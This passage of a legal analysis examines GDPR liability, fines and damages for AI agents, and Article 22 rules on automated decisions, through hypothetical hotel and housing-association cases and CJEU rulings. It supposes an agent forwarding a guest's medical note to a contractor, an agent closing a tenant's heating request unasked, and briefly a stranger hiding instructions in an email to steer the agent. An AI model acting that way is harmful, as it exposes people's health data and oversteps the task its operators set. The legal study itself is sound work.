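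Whether the hotel also infringed Articles 24 and 32 depends on its precautions. Under the CJEU's ruling on the intrusion at Bulgaria's revenue agency, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), national courts first identify the risks of the particular processing, including their likelihood and severity. They then examine whether the measures suited those risks, looking at how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice. The controller has some discretion in choosing its measures.

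Foreseeability matters because a controller can match its measures only to risks it can identify. The hotel that never tested its agent fails at the first stage. The careful hotel probably passes both stages. The hotel that ignored the warning probably fails, because Article 24 requires controllers to update their measures where necessary. The CJEU also held that an expert's report cannot automatically settle the matter. A certificate from the agent's supplier would therefore be useful evidence, but a court would still have to examine the hotel's own arrangements.

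### Fines

Deutsche Wohnen is a German property company with about 163,000 housing units. In June 2017, Berlin's data protection authority found that companies in its group kept tenants' data in an electronic archive, and that it was unclear whether they needed the data or would ever erase them. The authority asked Deutsche Wohnen to delete the documents, but the company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons. In October 2019 the authority fined it about €14.4 million for intentionally infringing several of the principles in Article 5 and the duty of data protection by design.

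A Berlin court closed the case because German law allowed fines on a company only for an offence by one of its managers or representatives. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not permit this condition, so an authority can fine a company directly, without first attributing the infringement to an identified person. But the CJEU also rejected the argument by Germany, Estonia, Norway and the Council of the EU that member states could impose fines without fault.

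The court noted that the factors an authority must consider under Article 83(2) include "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement", and that none of them suggests a blameless controller can be fined. It added that the legislature had not thought fines without fault necessary for a high level of protection. If some countries allowed such fines and others did not, protection would be uneven and competition distorted. An authority must therefore establish that the controller acted intentionally or negligently before fining it.

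The court explained that an authority can fine a controller that "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not it knew that it was breaking the GDPR. The authority can do so even if the controller's management neither acted nor knew of the infringement. On the same day, the CJEU also applied this test in the case about Lithuania's Covid app (C-683/21). It added that an authority may fine a controller for processing that a processor carried out on its behalf, unless the processor went beyond what the controller had agreed to. Having another company run the agent therefore does little to protect the hotel from a fine.

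The court borrowed this test from competition law, where the infringement is usually something people at the company did. The law firm Heuking (2023) observes that the court did not explain how to determine a company's intention or negligence independently of an individual's conduct. The gap matters more with AI agents. A company is liable for infringements by anyone acting on its behalf in the course of its business, but no person forwarded the medical note. Any negligence must lie in what people did earlier, such as connecting the mailbox, skipping the tests or ignoring the warning.

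The hotel that never tested its agent could probably be fined. It gave the software access to years of guests' correspondence and let it send email, and by early 2026 the Spanish authority had publicly warned that agents may send out data irrelevant to their task. The hotel that ignored the developer's warning is in a similar position. It might say that nobody there had read the warning, but the test includes what a controller must have known. This defence would be weak if the developer had sent the warning to its customers, and stronger if the warning had appeared only in a technical forum. The careful hotel has a good case against a fine, unless knowing in general that agents are unpredictable is enough for negligence.

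A controller's care also affects the size of the fine. Under Article 83(2), authorities must consider the controller's degree of responsibility, given its technical and organisational measures, and what it did to reduce the harm. The maximum fine depends on the provision infringed. For Articles 25 to 39, which include the duties on design, security and impact assessments, it is €10 million or 2 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the principles in Article 5 and the rules on legal grounds and health data, it is €20 million or 4 per cent. Article 24 appears in neither list. The duties that allow the fewest excuses therefore carry the higher maximum, and the requirement of fault protects a careful controller from it.

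Disobeying an order also carries the higher maximum fine. An authority could order the careful hotel to block attachments without finding it at fault. If the hotel ignored the order and the agent forwarded another note, the hotel could no longer say that it had been unaware of the problem.

### Damages

Under Article 82, the guest must show that the hotel committed an infringement, that she suffered damage and that the infringement caused it. The hotel escapes liability only if it proves that it is in no way responsible for what caused the damage.

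In C-667/21, the leading case on fault, the CJEU held that a controller's liability depends on fault, but that courts must presume fault unless the controller proves otherwise. *Privacy in Bavaria* (2024), a newsletter from the data protection authority for Bavaria's public sector (Der Bayerische Landesbeauftragte für den Datenschutz), calls this "a fault-based claim for damages with reversal of the burden of proof". The claimant was an IT employee of a German medical service for health insurers, which had written a report on his incapacity for work using information from his doctor. He had a colleague photograph the report and later sued, arguing that another service should have written it and that the archive was not secure enough.

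The burden of proof is therefore the reverse of that for fines, where the authority has to prove fault. If the hotel kept no record of how it set up the agent, that might make a fine harder to impose, but it would help the guest win her claim.

It is less clear what the hotel would have to prove. In the Bulgarian case, the CJEU held that a controller is not exempt merely because criminals caused the damage. It must prove that no breach of its own duties caused the harm. In practice, this means showing that its security was appropriate or that better security would have made no difference. Buzzoni (2024), in *One, Two, Three… Fault?*, notes that the court ignored its Advocate General's suggestion that a controller could escape by proving that it had not been negligent. A week later, in C-667/21, the court appeared to accept that suggestion. Buzzoni therefore sees two possible defences, one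 based on causation and one on the absence of fault. He adds that it is unclear whether EU or national law determines how much care the second defence requires.

A later ruling makes the second defence look doubtful. In the CJEU's *GP v juris GmbH* (C-741/21, 2024), a lawyer had told a legal database company in November 2018 to stop using his data for marketing. He received two advertising leaflets in January 2019, complained in April and received another in May. The company replied that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might not have followed instructions. It argued that, if so, it should be exempt from liability provided it had met its own duties under Articles 24, 25 and 32.

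The CJEU held that a controller cannot escape liability merely by showing that someone failed to follow its instructions. The controller must ensure that its employees apply those instructions correctly. When someone under its authority causes a data breach, the controller is exempt only if it proves that there is no causal link between the damage and any breach of its duties under Articles 5, 24 and 32. The court reasoned that the right to compensation would otherwise lose much of its effect.

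Although Articles 29 and 32(4) do not treat an AI agent as an employee, it would be odd if a hotel could avoid liability by blaming its software when it cannot do so by blaming its receptionist. An instruction such as "never forward medical documents" would therefore not be a defence by itself. The hotel also cannot treat the agent as an outsider like the Bulgarian intruders, because the hotel deployed it. The case would be closer to the Bulgarian one if a stranger had made the agent forward the note by hiding instructions in an email. The hotel would then have to prove that its security against such attacks was appropriate, or that its failings had not caused the damage.

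The first and third hotels would probably have to compensate the guest, since each breached its duty to take appropriate measures and the breach helped to cause the disclosure. The careful hotel's liability is less certain. If forwarding the note infringed Article 5 however careful the hotel was, that infringement caused the damage, and the wording of *GP v juris* leaves no exemption. If proof of careful conduct is enough to rebut the presumption of fault, the hotel might avoid liability because of its tests and filter. Liability seems more likely, because *GP v juris* is the later judgment and rejected a similar argument. But holding the hotel liable would give the word "fault" little effect, so a court might decide the other way.

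The guest still has to prove actual damage, not just an infringement, but the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Even a short loss of control over personal data can count, "however slight" the damage, and so can a well-founded fear that somebody will misuse the data. The compensation must cover the damage in full and no more. According to the CJEU, the criteria for setting fines do not apply, and neither the gravity nor the number of infringements affects the amount. A hotel that is liable despite taking care would therefore owe as much for the same damage as a hotel that took no care.

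Under Article 82(4) of the GDPR, controllers and processors responsible for the same damage are each liable for all of it. One that pays in full can recover the others' shares. This would help the hotel if the developer ran the agent as the hotel's processor and was partly responsible for the damage. It would not help if the developer had only sold a copy of the software, because the developer would then have no role in the processing. The hotel could still sue under its contract, but a published warning would weaken that claim too.

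### The results for the hotel

An asterisk marks a result that depends on a point the CJEU did not decide in any of the judgments above. None of those judgments involved an AI agent, so the results without an asterisk also apply existing rules to new facts.

| Consequence | Untested agent | Careful hotel | Ignored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringement of the rules on purpose and health data | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
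| Infringement of the duty to take appropriate measures | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| Corrective order | Yes, perhaps a suspension | Yes, but a limited one* | Yes, including a duty to act on warnings |
| Fine | Likely | Unlikely* | Likely |
| Damages, if the guest proves harm | Yes | Probably* | Yes |

In the first and third versions, an order could rest on the hotel's inadequate measures alone. The strict and proportionate views produce different results for the careful hotel, and the largest sums may depend on the entry for fines.

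### Whether known unpredictability amounts to negligence

The careful hotel knew that its agent could do things nobody had planned. Its tests support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. If the agent handles 4,000 changes a year, up to four wrongful disclosures a year would be consistent with those results. An authority might argue that a hotel that accepts this possibility cannot call such a disclosure unforeseeable.

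The best argument for that position starts from the wording of the test. The CJEU asks whether the controller could have been unaware that its conduct infringed the law, not whether it expected a particular event. The hotel's conduct was to run an agent that would eventually send somebody's private information to a company with no need for it. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one such disclosure in 4,000 bookings is about 98 per cent. An operator that knows this and proceeds has chosen to expose its guests to that risk, usually because the agent saves money. Treating the outcome as an accident would let operators avoid fines by using systems whose individual failures nobody can predict.

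The careful hotel can answer that this argument would remove the requirement of fault. Everyone who uses a learned system knows that it is unpredictable, so every unlawful output would be negligent, and authorities could impose the fines without fault that *Deutsche Wohnen* rules out. Hotels know that receptionists make mistakes, yet nobody concludes that employing one is negligent. In the Bulgarian case, the CJEU read Articles 24 and 32 as a system for managing risks that "in no way purports to eliminate" them. A controller that measures a risk, reduces it and accepts a small remainder is doing what those articles require. It would be perverse to treat its measurements as proof of negligence, particularly when a hotel that ran no tests would have no such figures.

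The authority describes the hotel's conduct as running an agent that will eventually disclose something, while the hotel describes it as running an agent with suitable safeguards. Neither description is wrong, and the CJEU's test does not determine which to use. The court developed that test for companies that knew what they were doing and disputed only whether it was unlawful.

The hotel has the better argument about general knowledge. An operator that knows only that a system is unpredictable does not know how often or how badly it fails, or what would prevent the failures, and negligence normally consists in failing to take a precaution that one should have taken. But the knowledge does make certain precautions necessary, such as testing the agent, limiting its access and reading the developer's warnings. The hotel that never tested its agent was negligent because it knew that the agent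 was unpredictable and did not try to find out more.

The answer can change at a larger scale. A hotel chain with the same agent and 400,000 changes a year could expect up to 400 wrongful disclosures on the same test results. It would have the means to run far more tests and a much stronger reason to do so. If those tests showed that the true rate was close to 1 in 1,000, it would be hard to call the remaining risk small. An authority could then argue that the chain was negligent to keep running the agent at that rate without a safeguard such as having staff approve any message with an attachment.

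Once a guest complains about a forwarded note, even the careful hotel knows that the agent can fail in this way. If the hotel leaves the agent unchanged and it forwards another note, an authority should have little difficulty proving negligence.

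## When a learned system may decide about a person

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a system makes a decision about a person, which the hotel's agent did not do when it disclosed something about a guest. Suppose the housing association uses a learned system to let its flats. The system reads each application, predicts whether the applicant will pay the rent, and emails a refusal to anyone who scores below a threshold. Because no person takes part in refusing the applicant a home, the association needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, even if the system predicts better than the staff and keeps the data perfectly secure.

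### A prohibition with three exceptions

Article 22 applies to a decision that is taken solely by automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples of legal effects. For similarly significant effects, recital 71 mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Refusing someone a flat is at least as serious as refusing them a credit card.

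None of these conditions depends on whether a system's decisions can be foreseen. A rule that rejects everyone earning less than €2,000 a month falls under Article 22 just as a learned system does, even though anyone could predict its decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved, the CJEU held that Article 22(1) is "a prohibition in principle" that applies even if nobody invokes it. The point had been unclear because the article gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which might suggest that a controller can go ahead until somebody objects. The Article 29 Working Party had taken the same position as the Court in its 2017 guidelines, but scholars went on disputing the point until the judgment, according to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026).

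The first exception covers decisions necessary for a contract, but the 2017 guidelines read "necessary" narrowly, so the exception fails if a less intrusive method would work as well. The association has to check whether applicants can pay before it signs a lease, but with 40 applications a month, it can have somebody read them. A bank that receives 40,000 a month has a better case for relying on the exception.

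The second exception covers decisions authorised by EU or national law, if that law contains suitable safeguards. The third is explicit consent. This is of little use to a landlord, because an applicant who must accept automated screening or go without a flat hardly consents freely.

If a national law authorises the decision, *SCHUFA* requires the law's safeguards to include the rights to obtain human intervention, be heard and challenge the decision, as under the other two exceptions. The safeguards must also require the controller to use appropriate statistical procedures, minimise the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects.

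Article 22 therefore contains both kinds of duty that the strict and proportionate views dispute. If no exception applies, an automated decision is unlawful however careful the controller is. If one does apply, much depends on whether the controller's measures are suitable, and some risk of error is acceptable if the controller has minimised it.

Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for special category data, such as health data. An automated decision may rely on such data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and again with safeguards. This rule is difficult to follow when a system reads free text. An applicant might mention chemotherapy to explain a gap in her employment, and the system might lower her score as a result without anyone at the association knowing. Removing such passages before the system processes them is more reliable than instructing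 it to ignore them, although it may still infer illness from the gap itself.

### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies banks and other businesses with information about people's creditworthiness. It places a person in a group of people with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to estimate how likely that person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

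The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, so the score played a determining role even though the bank sent the refusal.

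The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape Article 22 even though its score largely settled the outcome. The applicant could not then demand information from SCHUFA about the logic of the decision, because SCHUFA would not have made it. The bank might owe her that information but generally would not have it. The ruling places the duty on the company that knows how the score works.

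This partly answers the mismatch view, the objection that the law makes one party answer for knowledge that another holds. The court interpreted the existing wording to place responsibility on the party that had the knowledge. But it could do so only because of what the Wiesbaden court had found about lenders' behaviour. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of this finding of fact.

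SCHUFA's scoring still had to fall within an exception. German law regulates the use of credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this authorised producing them. The CJEU left that court to assess the German law, adding that no national law can authorise scoring that violates Articles 5 and 6 of the GDPR.

### Suppliers whose output others follow

The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, expects the ruling to apply to other suppliers when organisations rely on their output, for instance in recruitment, healthcare or insurance. A tenant-screening company is a likely example. If it collects data about applicants, computes a score and sends the score to landlords who nearly always follow it, its position is very close to SCHUFA's.

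The CJEU's ruling applies less directly to a developer that only supplies a language model, because it concerned one controller sending a score to another. If the association feeds applications into a model that the developer runs on its instructions, the developer is a processor, and the association both produces the score and acts on it. The association is responsible for both steps, so there is no gap in legal protection to close. It may still be unable to explain the score, but that results from its own choice of model.

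Whether a supplier's score counts as a decision depends on what its customers do with it. Suppose two landlords buy the same score. One rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while the other calls each of these applicants, asks for references and rejects 55. Under the court's reasoning, the score is probably a decision about the first landlord's applicants but probably not about the second's. The supplier cannot tell from its own records how each landlord uses the score. It could require customers to report how often they go against the score, or assume that they always follow it and comply with Article 22 in every case. The second option is safer, because busy customers tend to rely more on a score that has usually been right.

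### What counts as human involvement

A controller can also avoid Article 22 by having a person take part in the decision. The 2017 guidelines require more than a token review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider all the relevant data.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber, the ride-hailing company. Drivers from the UK and Portugal had lost access to their accounts because Uber suspected them of fraud. Uber said specialised staff had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, or that anyone had spoken to the drivers before deciding. In a parallel case, the court required Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose more about its automated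 decisions, including its use of a score for the probability of fraud.

The court put the burden on Uber to show what an employee contributed to the process, not just that one was involved. An association whose staff member clicks "approve" on each refusal would fail this test unless it could show that she had read the application and was free to disagree.

The largest penalty under Article 22 also concerns Uber. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the company just under €825 million in August 2026, citing Article 22 and the duty to inform people under Article 13. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and that persistently low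 ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. According to the authority's deputy chair, a person ought to have checked these decisions first. The authority investigated the years 2018 to 2022 after 171 drivers in France had complained.

Uber has appealed the Dutch regulator's fine. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that no human reviewed the deactivations. If that finding stands, the case will do little to settle how good a review has to be. It does confirm that a system need not be unpredictable for the rules on automated decisions to apply, since a rule that suspends drivers with low ratings does what its designers intended.

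Italy's data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo. The first fine, of €2.6 million in 2021, concerned the system that rated riders and determined their access to work. Foodinho had not ensured that the results were accurate and fair, and riders had no proper way to obtain human intervention or contest a decision. The second fine, of €5 million in November 2024, followed an investigation that began after the company deactivated the account of a rider killed in a road accident. The authority found violations, some unrelated to automated decisions, affecting more than 35,000 riders. The first decision is more useful to the association because the authority treated inaccurate scoring and the lack of a way to contest it as separate failings.

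Two German fines concern automated refusals of credit cards. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a customer with a good credit record and a regular high income. In September 2025 Hamburg's authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company that had refused applicants despite their good credit. The authorities fined both companies for not telling customers enough about why they were refused. Neither fine establishes that automated refusals are themselves unlawful.

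### How reviewers treat a machine's answer

These rulings assume that a competent person with enough time and authority will notice when a system is wrong. Several experiments have tested that assumption.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard risk categories with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and about 46 per cent.

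The system's suggestions alone were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms. The most experienced radiologists would have got about 28.5 right on average and the least experienced about 25, so only the most experienced group did better than the suggestions alone, and only slightly. The study was small, and a system that is wrong 30 per cent of the time is unusual. But the study began with a run of correct suggestions, which resembles ordinary work, where people come to trust a system because it is usually right.

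Recruitment is closer to the cases Article 22 covers. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. The experiment covered 16 occupations and 1,526 scenarios, with résumés of controlled quality. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. No real jobs were at stake. Recruiters who have to live with their choices might take more care, but they would probably also have less time for each application.

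*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader review that pooled 106 experiments, is somewhat more encouraging. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both. Human review therefore works best where the reviewer has information the system lacks, and worst where the system is already more accurate than staff, which is where organisations have the strongest reason to automate.

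### Whether a reviewer can correct what nobody can predict

A reviewer can correct a system without being able to predict what it will do. An editor can fix a typist's errors without knowing which ones to expect, by comparing the page with the manuscript. The association's reviewer needs a similar source to check the system's decisions against.

She has one for some errors. If the system misread a payslip or confused the applicant with somebody of the same name, she can check the documents. The applicant can also use the right to state a point of view to supply further evidence, such as a letter showing that a recorded debt was paid long ago. This is why it mattered that nobody had spoken with Uber's drivers. A driver accused of fraud for taking a long route may know about a closed road that is not in the data.

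The reviewer has nothing to compare the prediction itself against. Nobody can check today whether an applicant will fall behind with the rent in two years, and if the association refuses the applicant, nobody will ever find out. The reviewer can only replace the system's forecast with her own, which may be worse.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. If e is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those that she corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses, then e × d must be greater than (1 − e) × f. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and the reviewer reverses 40 of these but also 5 per cent of the 900 correct ones, which is 45. The association now has 105 errors instead of 100. With documents and the applicant's own account, she might reverse 70 of the wrong refusals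 and only 2 per cent of the correct ones, which is 18, leaving 48 errors.

This becomes harder as the system becomes more accurate. If only 1 refusal in 100 is wrong, the reviewer must be 99 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a correct one. Counting all errors equally is also too simple, because wrongly refusing a flat may harm the applicant far more than wrongly approving one harms the landlord. If the association gave wrong refusals five times the weight of wrong approvals, the required ratio would fall from 99 to about 20.

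Some errors cannot be seen in any single case. If the system refuses 30 per cent of applicants from one ethnic group and 20 per cent from another that pays its rent just as reliably, each refusal may look reasonable to the person reviewing it. Only a comparison across many applications will reveal the difference. *SCHUFA* mentions discrimination among the risks that Article 22 is meant to prevent, and for this risk a statistical audit is a better safeguard than a review of each decision.

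People may reasonably want human review even if it does not reduce errors, because a person can hear an applicant, apologise, make an exception and answer for the result. But a controller that presents review as its main protection against a system's mistakes should have evidence that reviewers catch them. The association could ask reviewers to form their own opinion before they see the score. It could also insert a few applications with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer who catches none of 20 such errors is not providing the meaningful involvement that the Amsterdam court looked for.

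The reviewer's workload matters too. A reviewer who must check 200 refusals in a seven-hour day has just over two minutes for each, so an association that sets this pace has chosen to make the review a token one.

### Agent actions that decide nothing significant

Most of what an AI agent does falls outside Article 22 because it has no significant effect on anyone. Booking a repair for Tuesday instead of Wednesday is a choice, but it hardly affects the tenant. The table applies the three conditions to actions the association's agent might take.

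| Action | Does Article 22 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a boiler repair for Tuesday | No | The effect on the tenant is small |
| Telling the contractor about the tenant's surgery | Probably not | The agent discloses data but does not determine how anyone treats her |
| Closing a request for heating repairs in January as a suspected duplicate | Probably | The tenant may spend weeks without heating |
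| Ranking applicants for a flat, where staff always offer it to the first | Probably | The ranking settles the outcome, as SCHUFA's score did |
| Drafting a refusal that an employee checks against the application | No, if the check is meaningful | A person takes part in the decision |

The second row is open to argument. The CJEU interprets "decision" broadly, to include acts that "may affect the data subject in many ways", and disclosing an illness can do serious harm. But recital 71 describes decisions that evaluate personal aspects of someone, and the boiler email did not evaluate the tenant. Article 22 therefore offers little protection against this kind of disclosure, which has caused most of the difficulty so far. Protection has to come from the principles of purpose limitation and minimisation and from the security duties.

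In the third row, the problem is a decision that nobody meant to automate. Suppose staff told the agent to "tidy up the list of open repairs", and it closed 30 requests that it took for duplicates. One of them reported a new heating fault. The association never meant to let software decide whether a tenant would have heating, so it did not look for an exception or tell tenants how to contest the result. Article 22 does not require the controller to have intended an automated decision, and SCHUFA sincerely believed that it made none, but that did not help it.

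The unpredictability of agents has a direct legal effect here, because an agent can turn an administrative task into a prohibited decision without anyone noticing. The association cannot list every way this might happen, but it can identify the acts that matter, such as refusing, cancelling, closing and reporting, and block the agent from performing them without approval. The approver would then have to read the requests, for the reasons given above.

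### Reform in the UK and the EU

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that the new rules permit significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where special category data are involved. A British housing association no longer has to show that screening by software is necessary for a contract. It needs an ordinary legal ground and must inform applicants, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide for human intervention.

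This change replaces the UK's prohibition with a duty of care and makes protection depend much more on the quality of human review. It also makes the use of special category data more legally significant. If the letting system uses the mention of chemotherapy, the association may have moved from the permissive regime to the restrictive one without knowing it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with three exceptions. The new text would instead allow such decisions "only where" one of those exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this abandoned the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. Logically, both versions permit the same decisions. The objection is stronger as a prediction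 about how courts would interpret the article, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and would have less reason to do so if the article began with a permission.

The other proposed change is more substantial. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The association with 40 applications a month could no longer lose the exception merely because its staff could read the applications. It would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the lease.

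Member states resisted the first change and accepted much of the second. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that left the structure of Article 22 unchanged. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, also kept the prohibition but clarified in a recital that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a further draft from May, restored the wording about a "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. These working texts preceded the position the Council announced on 21 October.

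In late October, negotiators were still waiting for the European Parliament's position, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The AI Act amendments already in force began in the same package, but the institutions separated them, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains, and they do not affect Article 22. In December 2026, a landlord or lender in the EU therefore still had to comply with Article 22 as adopted in 2016 and as the Court of Justice interpreted it in *SCHUFA*.

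## Explaining a decision whose rules were learned

When software rejects a rental applicant, she can contest the decision effectively only if she can find out what led to it. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. For years it was unclear whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, and recitals are not legally binding. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), some scholars found only a limited "right to be informed" in the GDPR, while others found a full right to explanation. Selbst and Powles (2017), as summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), thought the question was misframed because the GDPR's rights together required explanation in practice. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled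 the matter in February 2025.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose the logic involved. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. It had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score.

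D&B disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the company had done enough. CK appealed to the administrative court in Vienna, which noticed that the information she had received, including the score, suggested very good credit standing, even though D&B had profiled her as unable to pay €10 a month. D&B had apparently described a different calculation from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

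An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted D&B to hand over the data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required D&B to disclose all of this.

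### What the controller must explain

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. It reasoned that the Article 22(3) rights to state one's view and contest the decision are of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that people can understand which of their data the system used and how.

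Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow them. Much of the expert's list would therefore not have been an adequate explanation by itself. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic commentary, notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how heavily an agency weighs each piece of data.

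The court added that the controller must explain even when the operations are complex. This supports the strict view, since a company that chooses a model too complex to explain still owes the explanation. But the explanation it owes is fairly modest. For profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. According to the commentary, every explanation must include this information, but the judgment does not go that far.

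The word "actually" may be the hardest part of the ruling to comply with. D&B had to explain how it reached the unfavourable result and why that result differed from the favourable one it had reported. A clear and simple explanation does not satisfy the duty if it describes something other than what the system computed.

D&B could not refuse to give an explanation solely because of trade secrecy. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case and the outcome must not be a refusal to provide any information.

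This procedure lets an authority compare the explanation with the actual calculation even when the applicant cannot. It works less well for a landlord that licenses a scoring model and has never seen the formula. If the supplier's score determines the outcome, *SCHUFA* may make the supplier answerable. Otherwise the landlord needs a contract that obliges the supplier to cooperate.

### Self-learning systems and airline passengers

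The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) has excluded some learned systems from screening air passengers. *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) concerned a Belgian law based on the PNR Directive (2016/681), under which airlines hand over booking data and a national unit screens passengers for possible involvement in terrorism or serious crime. Article 6(3)(b) of the directive allows the unit to compare the data with "pre-determined criteria". The Court held that this wording rules out artificial intelligence in "self-learning systems" that can change the assessment process, including the criteria behind the result and their weights, "without human intervention or review".

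The court gave a second reason for this reading. The directive requires a person to review every match, but it might be impossible to understand why an opaque system flagged a particular passenger. Passengers could then lose their right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, especially when they want to challenge a result as discriminatory.

The exclusion does not automatically carry over to the GDPR. It rests on the word "pre-determined", which Article 22 of the GDPR does not contain. The GDPR also does not apply to authorities when they process data to prevent or prosecute crime. Finally, the court was interpreting the directive narrowly because it has the state screen very large numbers of travellers who are not under suspicion, which is a different situation from a landlord assessing 40 applicants.

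Even under the directive, the passage describes a system that can change its own criteria. If a developer trains a model once, has people test it and then freezes it, the model has learned its criteria but cannot change them, so it might fall outside the exclusion. The argument about opacity would still apply if nobody could tell why the model had flagged a passenger.

That argument is the most likely to matter under the GDPR, because the Charter applies wherever EU law does. An applicant refused a flat for reasons nobody can reconstruct would also struggle to prove discrimination. But the court wrote only that opacity "might" prevent understanding, so a controller that can supply the reasons can answer that argument.

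### One refusal under two rules

A small example with invented numbers makes it easier to compare the main methods of explanation. The housing association's letting system awards one point for every €50 of monthly income and seven for each year in the current job, and deducts 15 for each missed payment. It accepts anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has been in her job for three years and has missed one payment. She scores 40 + 21 − 15 = 46, so the system refuses her.

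In an inherently simple model, training may have produced the numbers, but anybody can read them, and the calculation is itself the explanation. SCHUFA introduced a score of this kind in 2026. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reports that consumers can now work out their own score, and Biallo (2026) describes it as a sum of points for twelve criteria. Disputes continued, and *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's consumer federation vzbv, deals with complaints about the new score's transparency. An applicant who knows that a missed payment loses 15 points still does not know why the deduction should be 15 and not five.

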